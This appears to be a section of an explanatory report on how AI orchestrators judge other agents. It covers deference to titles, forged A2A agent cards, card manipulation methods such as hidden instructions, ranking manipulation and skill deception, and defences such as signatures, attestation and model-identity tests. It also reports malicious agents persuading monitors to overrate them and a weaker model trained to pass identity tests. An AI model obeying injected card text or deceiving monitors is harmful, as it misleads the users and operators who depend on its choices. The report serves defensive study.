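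Deferring to an agent because of its experience is riskier when the question has a correct answer. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), five agents handled medical cases in sequence, and the third recommended something that conflicted with the guidelines. When the last two agents read a description of the third agent's experience, the group was always wrong, even though the description warned that authorities can be mistaken. Without the description, the group made no errors. The effect was far larger than the few points Vijjini and colleagues found, possibly because each agent had only one turn and the group couldn't discuss the case.

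Suppose four agents check whether someone can use the password-reset link twice, which would be a security flaw. Three say yes. The fourth, called "lead security architect", says no. In fact, each of them is right 70% of the time, they make mistakes independently, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The odds that the flaw is real are

(0.7 / 0.3)³ ÷ (0.7 / 0.3) = 5.4 to 1,

or about 84%. In an ordinary vote, the three would stop the release.

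Now suppose the three read the title and assume that the architect is right 95% of the time. They would calculate the odds as

(0.7 / 0.3)³ ÷ (0.95 / 0.05) = 0.67 to 1,

or about 40%. They would then withdraw their objection and let the page go live, so one titled agent would have outvoted three colleagues. Their calculation is correct, but the 95% came from a title that somebody typed into a prompt. If test results had shown that the architect really was right 95% of the time, yielding would have been the better choice.

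The three objections would also count for less if the agents were copies of one model, because they might all have made the same mistake. The company can avoid estimating any of this by requesting a reset link and trying to use it twice. The architect can still decide how to fix the flaw.

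## How can a false label win an agent a task?

Typing a model's name into an agent's description is as easy as typing "lead security architect". If the company with the password-reset page hires a reviewer over the internet, its orchestrator may have little other information about the reviewer, so it needs some idea of how far to trust the name.

### What a label is worth

Suppose agents that run on model A complete a certain task 80% of the time, and all other agents complete it 50% of the time. An agent carries the label "A", and the label is true with probability *q*. Its chance of success is

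0.8*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + 0.3*q*.

If another agent has no label but has completed 65% of a long series of similar tasks, it is the better choice whenever *q* is below one half, because an agent whose label is true half the time has exactly a 65% chance of success.

Forgery lowers *q*. Imagine that 100 agents offer the service, and that the 20 that run on A all carry the label. Some of the other 80 then add it falsely:

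| Share of the other agents that forge the label | Agents labelled "A" | *q* | Success rate of labelled agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 1 | 80% |
| 10% | 28 | 0.71 | 71% |
| 25% | 40 | 0.50 | 65% |
| All | 100 | 0.20 | 56% |

In the last row the label doesn't help the orchestrator, which would also get 56% by picking at random. It takes fewer forgers to lower *q* when the good model is rare. If only 5 of the 100 agents ran on A, 5 forgers among the other 95 would lower *q* to one half. Agents also gain the most from forging a label when orchestrators trust it most, so a label that starts out reliable may not stay reliable.

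The calculation assumes that a forger's only fault is mediocre work. A forger that steals the shop's customer data could do far more damage than one that fails the task.

When agents compete for work, a false label can be a problem even if labels only break ties. In the earlier example of choosing which agent repaired a broken file, a false name did no harm because no agent gained anything by being chosen. But if an orchestrator gives paid work to whichever equally good reviewer comes first alphabetically, a dishonest publisher can name its agent "AAA Review" and win every time. If the orchestrator chose randomly among three reviewers, that agent would have a one in three chance.

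### How an orchestrator reads a card

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe how an orchestrator hires an agent through A2A:

1. A user gives the orchestrator a task and the addresses of one or more providers.
2. The orchestrator requests the providers' agent cards.
3. It puts the free text from the cards into its language model's context.
4. The model decides which agent to use.
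5. That agent does the work and returns the result.

No person has to read the card. The weakness is in step 3, because the model choosing the agent also reads text written by the candidates' publishers. An attacker can therefore influence the choice before its agent has done any work that a security system could monitor. The attacker can register a new domain and publish a card there, or break into a legitimate organisation's website and replace the existing card. The second method is harder but more dangerous, because the new card inherits whatever trust the organisation had earned.

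Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list ten ways to manipulate a card:

| Aim | Method | What the attacker does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence the choice | Indirect injection | Puts instructions to the orchestrator's model in the text |
| | Ranking manipulation | Uses exaggerated claims, unsupported figures or comparisons |
| | Evaluator manipulation | Addresses instructions to an automated security check |
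| Misrepresent abilities | Skill deception | Lists skills that differ from what the agent does |
| | Skill chaining | Lists skills that are harmless alone but risky together |
| | Out-of-context skills | Adds skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose |
| Avoid detection | Unicode tricks | Disguises text with look-alike characters |
| | Context pollution | Buries the harmful part in irrelevant text |
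| | URL pivot | Sends the orchestrator to a deceptive address |
| | Metadata gaps | Leaves entries missing or contradictory |

An orchestrator's owner also needs to know what is wrong with a card. It may give a false name, give a true name but list invented skills, or make only true claims in slanted wording.

### A false name

Protocols differ in how agents find one another, which affects where an attacker can introduce a false name. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes central directories from peer-to-peer discovery. A central directory lets clients search for agents by skill, but an attacker can register an agent whose name and description closely copy a legitimate one. According to the survey, two protocols that use central directories, IBM's ACP and AGNTCY's protocol, didn't specify who was allowed to register. In a peer-to-peer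 system, a client can look up an agent directly by its identifier but usually can't search by skill. A2A supports both.

Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, compared A2A and ACP with CORAL, a protocol that registers agents on a blockchain:

| Protocol | How agents are found | Protection against false names | Basis of the assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
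| A2A | Agent cards | Optional signatures | Earlier publications |
| ACP | Registries, files or direct queries | Optional signatures | A simulation |
| CORAL | Blockchain registration | Identifiers tied to blockchain wallets | Tests of the official server |

CORAL specifies the strongest protection, but its server didn't enforce it. In all 50 trials, the server accepted a connection from a client that used an invented agent identifier. The server logged the mismatch but kept the connection open, and the intruder could read the session's messages. This shows that a system can accept a false name, but the intruder didn't win a task.

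The comparison can't rank the three protocols reliably. Louck and colleagues deliberately left signature checks incomplete in their ACP simulation, to imitate careless installations, and they didn't test A2A at all. They also treat A2A as immune to attacks that flood a registry with fake entries because it has no central registry, but A2A clients can use one.

The same paper gives a much more alarming figure, a success rate of up to 70% for spoofing during peer-to-peer discovery, and cites the survey by Kong and colleagues for it. But the survey's passages on discovery and agent spoofing describe how such attacks work and give no success rate. The table of attack success rates compiled by Ferrag and colleagues has no entry for discovery spoofing either. Without an identifiable experiment, we can't know which system was attacked or what counted as success, so the 70% figure shouldn't be used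 as evidence.

Kong and colleagues mention one real weakness that could help an impostor. An A2A client that fetches a card over the web relies on the site's security certificate to confirm that it has reached the right domain. Researchers found a flaw in the certificate company SSL.com's email check that could let attackers obtain valid certificates for other people's domains. The survey presents this as a route to agent spoofing but doesn't report that anyone has used it against agents.

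### A true name with a false skill claim

An agent may really run on model A and still be a poor choice for a task. Suppose A completes 80% of ordinary coding tasks but only 50% of security reviews. If the orchestrator uses the 80% rate when assigning a security review, it overestimates the agent's chance of success even though the label is true. Checking the signature on the agent's card wouldn't reveal this mistake.

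Kong and colleagues consider claimed abilities hard to verify, and point out that identity checks fail against an attacker with a legitimate identity and an exaggerated description. The deception can also continue after the agent gets the task. They cite work showing that malicious agents can persuade a monitor to overrate their contributions and underrate those of other agents. An orchestrator that relied on those ratings would then have a false performance record as well as a false card.

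Skill chaining is harder to notice because each claim can be accurate. An agent that reads customer lists may be useful, and so may one that sends emails, but an agent that does both can send a customer list to a stranger. An orchestrator that checks skills one by one could approve both without considering the combination.

The evidence that false cards can redirect work comes from controlled tests. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite an experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues in which manipulated cards sent orchestrators to an address the attacker controlled. They also cite A2ASecBench, a benchmark that tests whether A2A systems can withstand forged cards and cards that disguise an agent's abilities.

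### A true claim worded to win

Wording can affect the choice even if it adds no information. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, had GPT-4o and Gemini Pro choose an agent from a list of cards for 106 flight-booking requests. The list included two versions of the same ticketing agent, and the researchers changed one feature at a time:

| Difference between the two cards | Card the models preferred | How often they chose it |
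| --- | --- | --- |
| One name was three times as long, with the same meaning | Shorter name | 96.7% |
| One description appeared three times in a row | Repeated description | 89.6% |
| One description was positive, the other negative | Positive description | About 98% |
| Both descriptions had a similar tone | Slightly more positive description | 84% |

The repeated description is the clearest evidence of bias, because stating a description three times doesn't make an agent better at booking flights. The card with the single description was never chosen. All the remaining requests went to a general orchestrator agent that was also on the list.

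The preference for a positive description is less surprising, because a negative one may suggest something is wrong with the agent. The last comparison is closer to what an advertiser would do.

Suppose two agents compete for tasks, and both publishers describe their agents honestly. One agent succeeds 80% of the time and has a plain card, and the other succeeds 65% of the time and has a more attractive card. If the orchestrator picks the agent with the more attractive card 84% of the time, the average success rate is 0.84 × 65% + 0.16 × 80%, or about 67%, which is worse than the 72.5% it would get by tossing a coin.

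It isn't clear how far these results extend to other systems. The study covered one kind of request and two older models. It didn't include a trial with two identical cards, which would have shown how much their order in the list mattered. The wording might also have less effect on a model that is given test results next to the descriptions.

A misleading description can also help an agent in a registry search, because an orchestrator compares only the cards of agents that appear in the results. Kong and colleagues warn that publishers could stuff descriptions with keywords to rise in the results, as some websites do with search engines. They suggest adding some randomly selected agents to the final list so that good agents with plain cards have a chance to be seen. The orchestrator's model could still choose the agent with the most flattering description.

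### Instructions inside a description

As well as praising its agent, a publisher can give the orchestrator's model instructions. Language models receive both instructions and information as text, and don't always distinguish between them.

Qiao and colleagues tested this with a web page instead of an agent card. They asked an agent to summarise a page that contained an invisible instruction. When the agent had no protection, the instruction changed its behaviour in 90% of 50 trials, for example by making it imitate a duck. Instructions to take on a new identity, such as a sports analyst, worked in 98%.

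Telling the agent what not to do hardly helped, and attacks still succeeded 100% and 94% of the time. Adding a specific response step for the agent to follow cut those rates to 4% and 0%. A similarly strict procedure for reading cards might help an orchestrator, but it would need its own test because choosing an agent is a different task from summarising a page.

Tool descriptions are a closer comparison, because agents read them to decide which tool to use. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), instructions hidden in tool descriptions succeeded 42% of the time against a six-agent test system. Neither result measures how often attacks through agent cards succeed, but both show that text meant as a description can act as a command.

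### What real cards contain

To see whether such manipulation happens outside the laboratory, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for agent cards on 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid ones. Two people independently classified all the cards and agreed on 300. After discussing the other ten, they judged 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, at emc2ai.io. Its description claimed 94.7% accuracy and said that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" among crypto agents and blockchain analysis tools. That wording reads like advertising and also instructs any model that reads it to recommend Einstein.

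This is a real, documented case of a card worded to win tasks, but the researchers didn't show that an orchestrator chose Einstein because of its wording. They judged only the text of the cards, so the label "malicious" doesn't mean that the agent did anything harmful or that its accuracy figure was false.

The evidence of actual deception through false names and invented skills comes from laboratories. None of these studies documents a real task that went to the wrong agent because of its card. Such cases could appear as more companies publish cards. The search would have missed any cards kept in private registries, and with only one malicious card among 310, it is too early to estimate how common they are.

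### Screening cards before the choice

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues propose a defence called SecCard, which checks a card before the orchestrator's model uses it. Ordinary software first confirms that the required fields are present, then applies fixed rules to look for problems such as disguised characters, unsupported superlatives and skills that don't fit the description. A separate language model then classifies the card as benign, suspicious or malicious. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that tricks it can't make it take any action, but could still get a favourable verdict.

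To test the judges, the researchers took 60 benign cards from their collection and made ten manipulated versions of each, one for every method in their list. The table gives the share of three kinds of manipulation that five of the nine judges caught, and how often they wrongly flagged the original cards:

| Judge | Embedded instructions | Ranking manipulation | Skill deception | Benign cards flagged |
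| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 75% | 85% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98% | 52% | 95% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 62% | 62% | 26.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 52% | 23% | 13% | 5.0% |

Across all ten methods, GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the manipulated cards and Mistral Nemo caught 33.7%. These detection rates don't show how many of the cards would have fooled an orchestrator. Most judges in the table were worse at recognising ranking manipulation than direct instructions, probably because it looks much like normal advertising.

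The high scores for skill deception need caution. A judge that sees only the card can notice a claim that contradicts the rest of the text or sounds implausible, but it can't tell whether an agent that claims to review login code does it well. It couldn't distinguish a modest, believable lie from the truth, so the 98% applies only to deceptions like the ones in the test.

On the original 310 cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 that people had classified as suspicious or malicious. It also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the benign cards. An orchestrator that rejected every flagged card would turn away many honest agents. Having a person review the flagged cards would be slower but less wasteful.

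A builder could also limit how much promotional text reaches the orchestrator. For messages between agents, Kong and colleagues recommend extracting the key information in a structured form and removing anything meant to control the reader. If the builder did the same with cards, the orchestrator might receive only the facts that a candidate offers code review, accepts Python and requires a login. That would leave little room for flattery or hidden instructions, but a false entry under "skills" would pass through unchanged.

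## How can identity and skill be checked, and who should see them?

Before the shop hires an outside agent to review its password-reset page, its orchestrator needs to verify separately that the agent's card comes from the firm named on it and that the agent can review login code. It may also use a third check to identify the model the agent runs on.

### What a signature on a card proves

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The publisher signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the rules for A2A cards, which work roughly like this:

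1. The publisher's software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that the same content always produces the same text.
2. It signs that text and attaches the signature, an identifier for the key and the web address of the publisher's public keys.
3. The client sets the signature aside and puts the rest of the card into the same standard form.
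4. The client gets the public key and checks that the signature matches the text.

If someone adds a skill to the card after step 2, the text no longer matches and the check fails. AG2's *card signing*, a guide for agent developers, notes that the card keeps this protection when a client stores it or a registry passes it on. A secure web connection protects the card only on its way from the server.

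A signature identifies a card's author only if the client knows beforehand which keys belong to which firm. A forger can create its own key pair, sign a card in a well-known firm's name and attach the address of its own public key. The signature will match, but it shows only that the card's author also signed it. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that operators need a policy on which signers to accept and what to do when one of them withdraws a key.

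Two A2A maintainers presented version 1.0 as the protocol's first stable release in a talk at AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026), and listed signed cards among its new features. But publishers can still leave their cards unsigned.

### Attesting a skill

Even a perfect signature does not verify an agent's skills. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses that remain when everyone follows the A2A specification and uses every optional protection. They broke the specification into 929 statements, built a model of the protocol from them and had Claude search that model for possible attacks. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 15 distinct attacks that had passed an automatic check and confirmed 11.

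The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%. Of the 15 findings, 11 were correct, which gives that score only if the search missed nothing. But the reviewers judged only attacks that the search had proposed, so the protocol may have other weaknesses.

Publishers write their own skill entries and nothing in the protocol verifies them, which is a confirmed weakness. An attacker can validly sign a card that lists an invented skill, receive a task with confidential data, copy the data and return made-up results. None of these steps breaks a rule or triggers an error. Google Cloud's documentation calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept".

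Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party, the attester, could vouch for a skill by signing a statement that links it to the agent's identity, the agent's signing key and a validity period. The client would already hold the attester's public key and would ignore any key address on the card. It would need a valid attestation before handing over a sensitive task. In the password example, a security firm might test the reviewer on login code and sign an attestation valid for six months.

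The researchers checked this with Alloy, a program that searches a logical model for counterexamples. It found one for the current protocol and none for the version with attestation. The check covers only the rule's logic, so it can't show how often real attesters would be right.

The proposal doesn't settle who should attest, which tests they should use or who pays when an attester is wrong. An attester paid by publishers has a reason to be lenient. One that works for a marketplace may be stricter, but other marketplaces might not accept its judgement.

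An attestation can also become outdated, because an operator can replace the model and keep the same card and key. Suppose the attester tests the reviewer on 1 January and vouches for it for a year. If the operator switches to a cheaper model on 1 April, the attestation will cover an untested agent for nine months. A shorter validity period would reduce this gap but require more tests. The attester could also name the exact model version, but the client would still need a way to detect a switch.

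The skill gap may take a while to fix. It was not one of the two weaknesses that Lotfi and colleagues considered most severe and reported to the A2A maintainers, who are working with them on the specification.

### Trial tasks

A client can also test an agent itself. Return to the market where 20 of 100 agents run on a model that completes 80% of tasks, the others complete 50%, and every agent claims the good model. Suppose the client gives a candidate ten tasks with known answers and hires it only if it gets at least eight right. A good agent passes with a probability of 68% and a weaker one with a probability of 5.5%. The chance that an agent that passed is a good one is

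(0.2 × 0.68) / (0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.055) = 76%,

compared with 20% for an agent chosen by its label. But the client has to prepare and mark ten tasks for each candidate, and it turns away about a third of the good ones.

Trials work less well when an agent is hiding something. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that one example can prove an agent has an ability, but no number of tests can prove it lacks one. A reviewer could do honest work in the trial and steal customer data later. Its operator could also use a strong model for the trial and a cheap one for the job.

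### Does the service run the model it names?

Several research groups have built tests for that kind of switch. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify a model by the tools it chooses. They offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and ask it to schedule a meeting. They repeat this 50 times in each of 20 situations and do the same with a copy known to be genuine.

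Suppose the genuine model picks the three calendars 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the suspect picks them 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. The squared differences add up to 0.3² + 0.3² + 0² = 0.18. The test combines these sums across all situations. It then shuffles the answers between the two services 1,000 times to see how large the total gets by chance. It rejects the suspect if the real total exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

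AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models and never rejected a model compared with itself. Two older tests that compare text, MET and RUT, also distinguished every pair. But when an honest provider added its own system prompt, AgentProv wrongly flagged the provider in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for MET and 53% for RUT. This part of the study covered only five models.

Honest providers change things other than the prompt, though. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, tested services that really ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations, such as with reasoning mode switched off. All six existing methods they tried, including AgentProv, falsely detected a substitution in at least one configuration. Three of the legitimate changes altered the agent's behaviour more than swapping in any of three modified versions of the model did. Tolerating differences large enough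 to avoid these false detections therefore lets substitutes through.

When Lu and colleagues used coding tasks to compare services against a single standard configuration, the average false-accusation rate rose from 23.7% with one batch of tasks to 37.0% with four. A larger sample makes any difference easier to detect, including a harmless one.

The researchers' own method, CertClaim, starts from a list of the configurations the provider may use. It rejects the service only if no single configuration on the list explains all the evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced false accusations from 68.6% to 1.4%. CertClaim also separated substitutes from honest services almost perfectly in their tests. However, the auditor needs a list agreed in advance and access to the genuine model, either as a download or through its developer's own service.

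These results cast some doubt on estimates of how common substitution is. Wang and colleagues cite one audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama services, and another in which 11 of 24 resold services failed an identity check. Both audits compared each service with one standard configuration, so some honest providers may have failed because they used unusual settings. But settings can't explain every case, because the second audit documented a service that sold GPT-5 but ran the much smaller GLM-4-9B.

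A provider that substitutes a cheaper model on only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that this saves the provider money while leaving most answers unchanged. If 5% of requests go to the cheaper model, a 20-request test has a 36% chance of containing no substituted answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass such identity tests.

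An agent hired through A2A may be even harder to test, because AgentProv needs to offer the model a choice of tools, and an A2A agent does not reveal its tools or instructions.

### Registries, reputation and official guidance

Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute, published their report on 10 August 2026. They say it doesn't make policy recommendations, but it does set out which checks are possible in three settings:

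| Setting | What trust can rest on | Checks available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One organisation runs all the agents | Direct knowledge of each agent | Its own records and tests |
| Several organisations share rules | The agreement and shared systems | Shared identities, joint tests, a common log |
| Open internet | Mostly the other agent's behaviour | Voluntary credentials and reputation |

In the middle setting, a member can't see which model another member's agent uses unless the agreement requires disclosure. The agreement can also require members to test their agents together and to sign records of what those agents did. A signed record doesn't prove that an action happened, but it commits the member who signed it to that account.

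The open internet has technical standards for checking agents but mostly lacks the institutions needed to use them. An agent can have a decentralised identifier, which works without a central authority, and verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about it. A convention called Web Bot Auth lets agents identify themselves when they visit websites. But Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents. They compare this with website security before Let's Encrypt, which made certificates free and automatic.

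Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because the issuer has no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it. Issuers can use short expiry dates instead, but these work poorly for long-running agents.

Registries such as a2aregistry.org help agents find one another, and MIT's Project NANDA is building one that would include reputation scores for accuracy and timeliness. A reputation could tell a client more than ten trial tasks, as long as the reports behind it are independent. In a Sybil attack, one party registers many identities that praise one another. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers could confirm only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Owning many agents isn't fraud, but a score that treats their reports as independent would be easy to inflate.

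Linking every agent to a verified owner would let a registry discount praise from the same source. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat any unknown agent as potentially hostile, and to limit what it could damage, until such systems exist.

### Can agents learn whom to trust?

Anthropic tested whether an agent can judge its sources from experience alone. In each episode, a listener agent made 10 to 15 scored decisions, such as which of two routes to take. It couldn't see the routes and relied on four scouts, which were scripts rather than AI models. Each scout reported part of the truth, and their reports overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

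Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" drops the liar's reports once two other scouts have contradicted it. A model that did no better than "trust everyone" would have gained nothing from the contradictions.

The models differed more as the scout lied more often. Mythos 5 kept making the right routing decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally recovered more of the gap between the two rules, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios.

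So a strong model can sometimes do without labels, but the experiment made learning fairly easy because the scouts kept their identities throughout, only one of them lied, and the others could expose it. A shop with a single outside reviewer has no second report to compare. With two reviewers, it would notice a contradiction but wouldn't know which one to believe. Three dishonest scouts could also make the honest one look like the liar.

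Learning also takes time. A scout that lies in one report out of ten has a 59% chance of telling no lies in its first five, in which case even the best learner would still trust it. That risk may be acceptable for choosing routes, where a mistake leads to one bad decision, but learning does not protect against a reviewer that behaves well on nine small jobs and steals the customer database on the tenth.

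The scouts had no model names or credentials, so the experiment doesn't directly compare experience with labels. It does show that a listener needs a way to recognise the same source again. A fixed number is enough within one team, but among strangers, an agent with a bad record can register under a new number. Anthropic also points out that agents currently have no reputation to lose.

### The dispute over visibility

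Del Giudice and colleagues would show model families only to the orchestrator, because agents that saw them formed camps and took longer to agree. El Kandoussi also recommends neutral names. Reid and colleagues want every agent linked to an owner that any other party can verify, so that organisations can combine their records after something goes wrong.

Lotfi and colleagues give a security reason for making agents' identities visible. Suppose the shop's owner gives a job to agent A, which passes it to B, and B passes it to C. C needs a password for an outside service, so it sends a request back through B and A to the owner. The request seems to come from A, and the owner can't tell that C made it or that B will handle the password. If B is malicious, it can keep a copy. The researchers propose attaching a signed record of the whole chain to the request.

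Hiding identity has other drawbacks. It makes agents depend on the orchestrator, and an orchestrator that runs on a language model may be biased by names too. The voting games had no orchestrator, so they provide no evidence on this. Agents also can't take a colleague's expertise into account if nobody tells them about it. The teams that Pappu and colleagues studied usually did better when they knew who the expert was, but they didn't need to know which company had made the model. An orchestrator could report that an agent "passed 18 of 20 login tests" without giving its name.

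Showing identity has drawbacks besides the camps. It rewards anyone who forges a popular name, and firms may not want rivals to know how they built their agents.

The two sides disagree much less once they specify what they want to hide or show. Accountability mostly depends on knowing who operates an agent and who gave it the job, whereas the agents formed camps around labels in their prompts. Ordinary software can check and record an operator's identity without putting it in any prompt. Operators' names should be kept out of prompts too, since agents split into camps even over meaningless colours.

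Model identity is harder to separate, because someone needs it to find all the work affected by a faulty model, or to notice that three reviewers who agree are copies of the same model. Within one company, the orchestrator can keep a list of which model each agent uses. Companies that share an agreement can have whoever runs the shared system keep the list.

Strangers have no common orchestrator, but each could use a gateway, a program that handles its agents' outside messages. For the shop, it could work like this:

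1. The gateway checks the reviewer's signature, attestations and past work for the shop.
2. It decides whether the reviewer qualifies, using fixed rules instead of the description on the card.
3. It introduces the reviewer to the other agents as "reviewer 2", with its relevant test results, and records the real identity in a log.
4. If someone later finds a fault in the reviewer's model, a person uses the log to find the code it approved.

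The two companies' gateways would have to agree on the neutral names and, if going first is worth money, assign them at random. Agents might still recognise one another by style.

A gateway adds work and is another program that an attacker could break into. A small user with a single agent may not have one, so the agent that reads the cards would also work with the partner it picks. That agent could choose the partner in one session and start the work in another that contains only a neutral name and the test results. Nobody has tested whether this separation keeps the benefits of both showing and hiding identity, but the voting games could be adapted to test it by giving real identities to a separate program and numbered names to the voters.
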